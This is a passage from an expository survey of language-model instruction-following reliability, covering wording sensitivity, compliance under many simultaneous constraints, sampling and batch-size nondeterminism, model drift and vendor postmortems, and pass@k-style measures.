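The cousin prompts vary freely, so it is hard to tell which feature of a rewording caused a failure. Zhan and colleagues published a narrower comparison in October 2026. They wrote 100 short factual tasks, each requiring an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They then varied the sentence stating the requirement while keeping the task, the required word count and the checker the same. Thirteen models from seven companies answered each version three times.

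The main results cover 11 of the models. The researchers set aside two Gemini models whose saved answers averaged about three words whatever the target, because they couldn't exclude a fault in how their software had collected the replies. The experiment had two runs with different sets of wordings, and two wordings appeared in both. These are the compliance rates in percent:

| Wording | First run | Second run |
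|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 | |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 | |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8 | |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 | |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | | 36.9 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | | 34.0 |
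| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 | 27.9 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | | 25.2 |
| Use no word count except N | | 18.7 |

The plain wording scored almost the same in both runs, so chance variation between identical prompts can't explain differences of 20 or 30 points in the average. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a similar effect when models selected genes from the same experimental data. Two similar prompts led to different selections, even when each prompt gave highly stable results over repeated runs. However, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been a reasonable response to a different request.

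Difficulty with negation can't be the only cause of the differences in the word-count results. The clumsy double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain instruction. The researchers also tried two longer positive sentences on nine of the models. On these models, the plain wording scored 54.9 percent, while "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" scored 48.2 percent. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7 percent, which was 18.2 points below the plain wording and only 2.9 points above "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Zhan and colleagues conclude that length, the position of the number and negation all contribute.

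The phrase "exactly N words" may also explain the differences in the table. The three best wordings all contain it, and every wording without it did clearly worse, including the positive sentence that broke it up by moving the number to the end. Models may have learned a strong link between this phrase and counting, much as Sun and colleagues' models did better with instructions they had seen in training. But this pattern was noticed only after the results were in, and no wording in the experiment tested the phrase on its own.

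Averages also hide how much the models differed. These are four of the nine, in percent:

| Wording | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.7 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 49.3 |
| Longer | 64.3 | 63.0 | 55.0 | 34.7 |
| Number at the end | 35.7 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 21.7 |
| "Avoid using any number…" | 83.0 | 44.7 | 42.0 | 5.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 handled the wording on which Claude Haiku 4.5 almost completely failed, but its score fell 45 points when the number moved to the end of a positive sentence. That change barely affected GPT-5.5. A user who learned which phrasings to avoid with one model could be wrong about the next, even if both come from the same company.

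For the same reason, the choice of wording can decide which model looks best. Zhan and colleagues compared models under the plain wording and under "Use no word count except N". Among pairs of models that didn't tie under either wording, the winner changed in 24.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. With the other four wordings in that run, the winner changed in between 7.4 and 18.5 percent of pairs.

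### Beyond exact word counts

Wording also affects compliance with other requirements, though not always in the same direction. When six of the models had to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance was 77.4 percent with a positive instruction, 55.3 percent with a prohibition and 44.3 percent with an "avoid" wording. Most failures with the "avoid" wording left the keyword out altogether. Compliance fell from 70.3 to 9.3 percent for GPT-4o mini but rose slightly, from 88.0 to 91.0 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

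The effect was smaller when the requirement was easier. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the same six models complied 89.4 percent of the time under the positive wording and 80.6 percent under "avoid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 and 98.7 percent. Wording probably matters most when a requirement is near the limit of what a model can do, because more of its choices are then between nearly equal options.

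In a test of JSON, a strict format for exchanging data between programs, average compliance rose from 13.1 percent with the positive wording to 20.6 percent with "avoid", an apparent reversal of the pattern. GPT-4o mini accounts for the rise. Its compliance went from 7.0 to 55.0 percent, while the average of the other five models fell slightly. A wording that harms one kind of request can therefore help another, at least for that model.

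Wording also affects results unrelated to format. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far an assertive framing shifts models' answers about African-language content. The answers shifted in the same direction under three wordings of the prompt, but the size of the shift ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points. In a smaller test in the Ghanaian language Twi, a paraphrase reduced the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the tracked answer from 70.8 to 4.2 percent.

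### Whether the objection applies to word counts

Rigid scoring can't explain most of the word-count results. A checker that counts words may fail an answer because of a heading, but openings such as "Here is" appeared in fewer than 0.4 percent of the answers under every wording. The answers missed the target length by an average of 0.7 words under the plain wording and almost three words under "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

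Both findings can be right, because rewording a request can change compliance a great deal while leaving accuracy nearly the same. When asked for the symbol for gold in exactly five words, GPT-5.5 wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." When told to use no word count except five, it wrote "Au". A judge of the kind Hua and colleagues used would rightly mark both replies correct, because the model's knowledge had not changed, but only the first reply has five words.

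The objection is stronger for the JSON test. Both Claude models scored zero under all three wordings, but the checker rejected any reply with extra text around the data. Models often wrap JSON in formatting marks that a user could easily remove, so the zeros may be due more to the strict checker than to the models.

In this experiment, Zhan and colleagues turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning and capped every output at 120 tokens, which left models little room to draft an answer, count the words and correct it. Senthil Kumar found that reasoning helps most with this sort of requirement, so the same models might do much better in ordinary use. Few people need an answer of exactly eight words, and even fewer would phrase the request as "Use no word count except eight". In IFEval++, natural rephrasings of more ordinary requests lowered the best models' performance much less.

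### Whether people are as sensitive

The complaint that models are capricious assumes that a person would respond to two equivalent wordings in the same way. Zhan and colleagues asked five people to judge the plain word-count instruction and five of its avoidance or exclusion forms. For each wording, at least 90 percent of the judgements were that it required exactly N words. The judges were unanimous about the plain wording and about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models complied with the latter 12.2 points less often. The judgements establish that the wordings share a meaning, but people who agree on what an instruction means may still act on it differently.

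In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same altered instructions for two tasks: rating how offensive a comment was and naming the emotion in a short text. The changes included typing errors, a reversed list of labels, different names for the labels, added definitions and a warning to be careful. Ten people labelled each text under each version of the instructions, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Five open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, labelled each text 100 times per version.

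For every change, the researchers measured the distance between the labels given under the original and altered instructions, where zero means that the two sets of labels had the same proportions. Models reacted strongly to particular changes, while the distances for people were nearly the same whatever the change. Adding "or" before the last label on the offensiveness scale gave a distance of 0.31 for people and 0.10 for Mixtral 8x7B, and reversing the order of the labels gave 0.32 and 0.48. Over all the changes, the standard deviation of the distances was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. The average distance was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but most of the human distance was probably ordinary disagreement between different people, since ten human answers per text give a much noisier picture than a hundred model answers.

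People's answers to both tasks also shifted by statistically significant amounts, mostly after changes that had affected the models, such as new names for the labels or a finer scale. Reversing the labels shifted people's offensiveness ratings too, though less than it shifted most of the models' ratings. In the emotion task, a request to be careful affected people more than the models. Li and colleagues conclude that humans and models are both sensitive to which labels are available, and that people cope better with typing errors and reordered lists.

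Some of that shared sensitivity is reasonable, because changing a scale's labels slightly changes the question. Both tasks also called for judgement and had no single correct answer, so the comparison doesn't show how often people would miss a word count if the request were reworded. Zhan and colleagues' annotators only read the instructions and did not have to write answers.

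## Why several requirements in one request fail together

Most of the tests so far concerned one or two requirements at a time. Longer lists fail more often, and much of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model meets each of $k$ constraints with the same probability $p$, and meeting one makes it neither more nor less likely to meet another. The probability of meeting them all is then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k$$

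If a model meets each constraint with probability $p = 0.95$, independently of the others, it meets all of them 95 percent of the time with one constraint, 77 percent with five and 60 percent with ten. To meet all ten 90 percent of the time, it would need to meet each one about 99 percent of the time.

How often a model meets every constraint in a request depends on whether it tends to miss several in the same response. A model that misses each of ten constraints 5 percent of the time would meet all ten in 95 percent of its responses if the misses always occurred together, but in only half if it never missed two in the same response.

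The rule also assumes that $p$ stays the same as the list grows, which it often doesn't. In Harada and colleagues' writing test, GPT-4o succeeded 94 percent of the time with one constraint, which would imply 54 percent with ten. It actually met all ten 21 percent of the time, which corresponds to about 86 percent on each. The decline was still regular enough that a formula fitted to prompts with up to nine constraints predicted the rate of full success with ten to within about 3 points on average.

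### One to twelve constraints at once

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with between one and 12 constraints, drawn from a pool of 36 types. Programs checked every constraint and screened out combinations that no response could satisfy. A prompt with four constraints might ask for an essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, avoids the letter "e", uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

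The average compliance rate for each constraint fell gradually as the number of constraints $k$ rose:

$$\text{average rate} = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$$

Each added constraint thus left the rate at about 92 percent of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to 12 were off by an average of 0.2 points. The rate at which models met every constraint in a prompt fell much faster. They met a single constraint 70.7 percent of the time. With eight constraints, they met each one about 41 percent of the time but met all eight in only 5.7 percent of responses. With 12, they met all of them in 1.4 percent.

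These are the results for six of the models. The middle columns give the percentage of constraints met, and the last gives the smallest number of constraints at which full success dropped below 50 percent.

| Model | One constraint | Each of eight | Full success below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 80.2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9 | 66.3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 30.2 | 4 |
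| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 12.1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 43.0 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4 | 14.7 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 performed best, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50 percent with three constraints or fewer. The decline is smooth and the 50 percent threshold is a choice, so the data don't show a particular number of constraints beyond which models fail. Vasileva nonetheless calls the drop a phase transition and compares it to the limits of human short-term memory.

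Some low scores come partly from the test set-up. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, which reasoning can use up before the answer is finished. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384. The prompt also told models to put the final answer between tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 often left the tags out, so the checkers read their working notes as part of the answer. Leaving out the tags is itself a failure to follow instructions, but it makes these models look worse at the other constraints than they probably are.

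### Why 5.7 percent is higher than the rule predicts

If a model met each of eight constraints 41 percent of the time, the product rule would give $0.41^8$, or about 0.08 percent. The observed 5.7 percent is about seventy times that.

The main problem is that 41 percent is an average over very different models and constraints. If one model meets each constraint 80 percent of the time and another does so 2 percent of the time, their average is also 41 percent. The first would meet all eight constraints in about 17 percent of responses and the second almost never would, so their average for meeting all eight is more than 8 percent.

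Applying the rule to Vasileva's 15 models, using each model's own rate at eight constraints, gives an average of about 1.5 percent. GPT-5.5 accounts for roughly three quarters of that. Differences in difficulty between constraints raise the figure further, because a prompt with mostly easy ones has a much better chance of full compliance than the average rate implies. The missing tags also made many constraints fail in the same responses, which left more of the other responses fully compliant.

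Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. Across 601 pairs of constraint types, the average correlation between failing one and failing the other was 0.067, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. Correlations were highest for pairs that depend on the same feature of the response. For example, an acrostic spelling "DREAM" needs five sentences, so a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both the acrostic and the sentence-count requirement. That pair had a correlation of 0.50.

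Because the constraints were nearly independent, a user can't do much better by choosing ones that go well together; hardly any pair helped each other. The number of constraints still matters. The average rate fell from about 71 percent with one constraint to about 41 percent with eight, so a longer list made individual requirements harder to meet, even though it didn't make particular pairs fail together. Weak correlations can also add up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs.

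The baseline can easily mislead, as it does in one of Vasileva's own comparisons. Full success was higher than the product of the constraints' average rates for nearly every number of constraints, and the largest excess, 26 points, was for prompts with only one. Cooperation between constraints can't explain that excess, because there was only one constraint. The average rates included results from prompts with many constraints, which made them too low a baseline for prompts with few.

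### Which constraints fail first

Some constraints that are trivial alone become unreliable in company. These are the average compliance rates, in percent, for seven that the models almost always met when nothing else was required:

| Constraint | Alone | Average over all list lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Use no digits | 99 | 83 |
| Include given words | 98 | 80 |
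| Give a set number of bullet points | 99 | 67 |
| Write a set number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| Spell a word with the first letters of the sentences | 99 | 50 |
| Write a set number of paragraphs of a minimum length | 100 | 40 |

Compliance with constraints on the structure of a text fell about twice as fast, relative to its starting rate, as compliance with constraints on particular words or letters. A model can include a required word by writing it once. To meet a paragraph or sentence count, it has to keep track of the count until the end of the text, while other requirements affect how it writes each sentence.

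Vasileva gave responses partial credit, so a 48-word response to a request for 50 words fails the check but scores 0.96. As more constraints were added, compliance tended to fall faster for those with a large gap between partial credit and full compliance. This fits the idea that models understand such constraints but lose track of them. However, a constraint's difficulty alone predicted the decline almost as well, so the gap may not be the underlying cause.

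In one prompt, the only constraint was to write seven sentences whose word counts formed a palindrome, with the first matching the last and so on. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted, counted and revised, but its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B met the constraint by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, though few readers would prefer its essay.

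Letter bans are an exception to the tracking explanation. Models obeyed a ban on a letter 47 percent of the time when it was the only requirement and 45 percent of the time when it was in a list of eight or more. About 71 percent of violations came in the first fifth of the response, so models tended to break the ban early or not at all. Models did badly on the ban when it conflicted with another requirement. If a prompt forbade a letter but also required words containing it, they nearly always used the words.

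*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a related experiment by Mittal (2026), which combined format requirements with increasingly difficult tasks. Compliance fell most for requirements that apply at the end of a response, by up to 50 percent, and hardly fell for prohibitions. A model solving a long problem may have forgotten the required closing phrase by the time it finishes, much as in the failures that Fu and colleagues found after long reasoning.

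A constraint's position in the list seems to matter less consistently. Vasileva shuffled the lists and found that position explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in compliance. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested lists of up to 20 constraints and found that most models did better on the earlier ones, but Claude and Gemini models did better on the later ones. Vasileva's analysis pooled the models, so opposite tendencies may have cancelled out.

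### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first was an instruction to plan before writing. It made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same token limit but no planning instruction. Two of the models always produced a plan and the third did so 56 percent of the time, so they weren't ignoring the instruction. A larger output limit was more useful. With it, and without any plan, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped below half at five constraints instead of three.

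In the second experiment, the models had to check and revise their own responses. Full success rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not improve. The extra pass probably helped DeepSeek most because more of its first attempts contained errors it could fix.

The last remedy was to give GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts at each prompt and count a success if any attempt met every constraint. At best, this raised full success by 22 to 24 points. If the attempts had failed independently, the gain would have been 51 to 54 points. The five responses were almost always different, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Failures can therefore be nearly independent between the constraints in one response and still be strongly related between repeated attempts at one prompt.

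None of the remedies removed the decline. They also don't show whether reasoning helps, because asking a model for a plan is different from using a model trained to reason. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that turning on thinking raised Qwen3.5 27B's full success from 22.3 to 37.6 percent, although its average response grew from about 700 tokens to well over 5,000.

### How far this applies to real requests

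Some of the prompts in Basmov and colleagues' GitHub collection had five or more constraints, so Vasileva's range includes realistic numbers. But few people would want many of the constraints, such as writing an essay without the letter "e". The pool also contains no requirements about tone, audience or factual accuracy, because a simple program can't check them. At 12 constraints, about 98 percent of random combinations were contradictory, so the remaining combinations were an unusual selection.

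Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on requests closer to ordinary use, with constraints introduced over a conversation. They kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries. In one set, programs checked demanding format rules, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. The average share of responses that met every constraint fell from 33.4 percent with one constraint to 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three, while the success rate for each individual constraint stayed between 33 and 40 percent. Models failed more often because they had to meet several hard constraints at once, not because each constraint became harder.

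The other set contained everyday requirements, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. The models met 90.6 percent of these requirements, but each task had 6.8 on average, and the share of tasks in which a model met every requirement ranged from 53.0 to 76.5 percent. Three language models judged the responses, and a model's score could differ by up to 8.7 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, had also written the tasks, served as one of the judges and supplied the solutions used to decide which tasks to keep. These roles may have contributed to its lead, but every model met individual requirements more often than it met all the requirements in a task.

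Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns, but longer conversations may be harder. *SEQUOR* (2026) used constraints drawn from real chats, such as making every reply snarky. According to Kutomanov's review, accuracy in that study fell by more than 11 percent over 50 turns with one constraint and by more than 38 percent with several.

Models can follow much longer lists when the rules are easier. Eliav (*Prompt Design at Scale*, 2026) gave models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, most of them simply requiring or forbidding a word. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8 percent of responses with 10 rules, 75.0 percent with 20, 23.8 percent with 40 and none with 80. By the product rule, the result for 10 rules corresponds to following each rule about 99.4 percent of the time. The number of instructions a model can handle therefore depends heavily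 on what they require.

Prompts for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can be far longer than the messages people type into a chat. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models that are now old on instructions from real agent applications, and found that almost no response followed all of the instructions when they exceeded 6,000 words.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, on writing documents. Some tasks gave an outline with separate requirements for each section, and on these the three models' average scores were 0.94, 0.88 and 0.95 out of 1. On tasks with no outline, where the requirements applied to the whole document, the scores were 0.66, 0.65 and 0.84. The drop may partly reflect how the test scores whole documents, because the two kinds of task differed in other ways and the much smaller GPT-5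 nano scored 0.71 on the second kind, above GPT-5.6 Sol.

These scores are weighted averages over individual requirements and don't measure how often a document met all of them. If a model met each of 20 independent requirements 95 percent of the time, it would meet all 20 only 36 percent of the time. A user who checked such a document would therefore usually find something wrong, even though the model had done nearly everything they asked.

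## Why the same request gets different answers

A language model may give different answers to the same request. A post on John D. Cook's blog describes two colleagues who wanted to know whether a program that calls OpenAI's models could make them reason for longer. One asked ChatGPT, which answered that this was impossible. The other asked essentially the same question in a separate copy of ChatGPT, which answered that it was possible and named the feature to use. The contradiction could have come from the wording, each person's custom instructions or their earlier conversations, and the writer had no convenient way to find out which.

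Two people who matched all of these exactly could still get different answers. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, the server's arithmetic can vary slightly between runs, and the company may have changed the product between their requests.

### Sampling and temperature

Chat software normally draws each token at random according to its probability, which is known as sampling. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. It enters the formula that turns scores into probabilities:

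$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary formula. A lower temperature gives the leading tokens a larger share of the probability, and a higher one evens out the shares. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score.

Suppose a user has asked for exactly eight words and the model has written "Kidney failure raised blood potassium, slowing the heart", which already has eight. These are invented probabilities for the next token:

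| Next token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| "rate" | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| "and" | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "muscle" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Only the full stop keeps the sentence within the length limit. At a temperature of 1, a user who sent this request ten times would get about six sentences of the right length and four that were too long. At 0.5, about one in six sentences would be too long.

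Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent, but it improves compliance only if the right token already has the highest score. If "rate" had the highest score instead, the model would write too many words every time at temperature zero, while at temperature 1 it would sometimes get the length right by chance.

A low temperature also does little to settle near ties. At $T = 0.1$, the model would choose the full stop in the table more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if the two most likely tokens had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 at $T = 1$, the model would choose the first only about 63 percent of the time at $T = 0.1$.

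Many services also exclude very unlikely tokens from the draw. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains that Claude considers only the most probable words whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This method, called top-p sampling, prevents nonsense, but it would not prevent the nine-word sentence, because "rate" is a plausible next word.

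### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even with random sampling turned off, a language model often produces different text from identical prompts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces the differences to rounding and to the number of requests a server handles at once.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

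Thinking Machines reject, for language models, the common explanation that the order of addition varies because a graphics processor divides the work among many cores and adds their results in whatever order they finish. The calculations that produce a model's reply normally contain no step that depends on which core finishes first, and when Thinking Machines repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one processor, the result never changed.

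The order of the additions changes with the size of the batch, which is the group of requests from different users that a server processes together to save time. When the batch is large, each core can do whole sums. When it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split a sum between several cores and combine the parts, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, though not on what they write.

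The resulting differences are tiny, and the same token usually still ranks first. But when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can reverse their order, as rewording a request can, and the replies differ from that point on.

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to a sentence about where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the splits that produced the 80 versions must have come later. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were the same.

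This consistency makes the software slower. In a separate test on one processor, the standard software produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds, while the consistent version took 42 seconds even after some improvement. That may be acceptable for research, where people need to reproduce results, but it is a large slowdown for a busy chat service.

Removing the dependence on batch size removed the variation, which is convincing evidence that this dependence was the cause. The experiment provides less evidence of how much the variation harms users. Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, and the researchers compared only whether the texts were identical, not how good they were. Variation would be more likely to violate a strict word limit, because one extra word is enough to break it.

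### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had kept available to developers. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. These are some of the results for GPT-4, in percent:

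| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Programs that passed their tests exactly as delivered | 52 | 10 |
| Programs that passed after removal of any extra text | 52 | 70 |
| Put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets as instructed | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Left out "sorry" and "as an AI model" as instructed | 74 | 19 |
| Correct answers when running a search program | 1.2 | 37.8 |

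The medical exam score fell by only about four points, while compliance with the instruction about square brackets almost disappeared. Someone who tracked only the exam score would have missed the drop in compliance, which matters when a program reads the answers.

The dispute centred on the two rows about programming. The prompt asked for "the code only", but the June version usually wrapped the code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running. In July 2023, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the test hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct, so an attempt to be more helpful had counted against the newer model. The later version of the study includes that check, and the results largely support the objection. With the extra text removed, the June version solved more problems than the March one, although it was worse at following the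 instruction about format.

The other dispute concerned prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the study's first version, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 percent of 500 primes in March and 2.4 percent in June. But the test contained only primes. AI as Normal Technology tried 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The reply concluded that neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime.

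Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with as many primes as non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The choice of test numbers probably explains the disagreement. The reply had left out any number divisible by a prime below 30, while the revised study included easy cases such as 16,450, which is even and therefore not prime. The March version could evidently recognise many of these as non-prime.

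Part of the decline was a failure to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote about four, just enough for an answer. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 9.

The June version wasn't worse at every instruction. The March version's 1.2 percent in the last row of the table came largely from replies that broke the format the search program required. The instruction about square brackets was also a harsh test, because the June version did use the brackets but kept using a capital letter.

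On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27 percent of the questions in June than it had in March. Random variation can't account for a change this large, because running the March version twice changed only 2.8 percent of the answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0 percent.

In its reply to the study of GPT-4, AI as Normal Technology distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour, which companies regularly adjust through further training. On this view, the study did not prove that GPT-4 had lost an ability. The reply also acknowledges that this is little comfort to a user whose tested prompt has stopped working.

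### Faults that degraded Claude in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had become worse. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual feedback, but later traced them to three faults in the systems that ran the model.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests on 5 August. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

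Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The last fault sometimes made the software drop the most probable token when it searched for the most probable ones. In the eight-word example, that would remove the full stop from the table and force the model to write a ninth word. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

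Anthropic's regular tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or the time of day. Users could not check this, but they were right that something had changed.

### The Claude Code case of 2026

The following April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) again found three causes, although this time two of them were deliberate changes.

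On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program seem frozen. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. The company restored the old setting on 7 April after complaints.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

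The last change was an instruction in the system prompt, which is text that a company places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. On 16 April, Anthropic added limits of 25 words for text between uses of software tools and 100 words for most final answers. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3 percent drop in one evaluation, and it withdrew the limits on 20 April. Until then, users had in effect been sending prompts with two constraints they hadn't written.

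The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and erratic decline. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints had a real basis, although the models themselves were not the cause. Developers who called the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected, so a benchmark run that way would have shown no decline.

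Both accounts come from the company responsible, which alone has the full records. The 2026 case also has some outside evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, with less reasoning. InfoQ (2026) points out that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in that analysis, though the symptoms the two describe match closely.

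These cases don't show that every complaint about a declining model is correct. In 2023, sceptics suggested that people simply notice more of a model's limits as they use it more, and that may often be true. A user who sees only the answers can't easily tell whether the model has become worse or its existing limits have become more noticeable.

### Measuring success over repeated tries

Because answers vary, one try per prompt gives an incomplete picture. Two measures describe what happens over $k$ tries. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one try succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that they all do. If every try has the same independent chance $p$ of success, then

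$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they run each prompt $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and work out what would happen if they picked $k$ of those tries at random:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ tries from $n$. Suppose a model writes the eight-word explanation six times and gets the length right five times. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries, and each includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 100 percent. Five of the 15 leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 percent. The ordinary score for a single try is 5/6, or 83 percent.

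Which measure matters depends on the use. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works cares about pass@k. A program that sends the same kind of request all day and acts on every reply needs a high pass^k.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used both measures on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a strict formatting rule. The benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The variants may have different answers, so they differ from the original more than paraphrases would.

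The researchers ran every prompt six times on 18 models, zero-shot and without tools or a system prompt. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, requires four successful tries at each of the four prompts, or 16 in all. It resembles reliable@k but adds repetition. These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 across a family |
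|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

The best five of the 18 models succeeded on 96 to 98 percent of single tries but averaged 85.8 percent when all 16 tries had to succeed. If every try had an independent 97 percent chance of success, all 16 would succeed about 61 percent of the time ($0.97^{16}$), so the failures must cluster on certain prompts.

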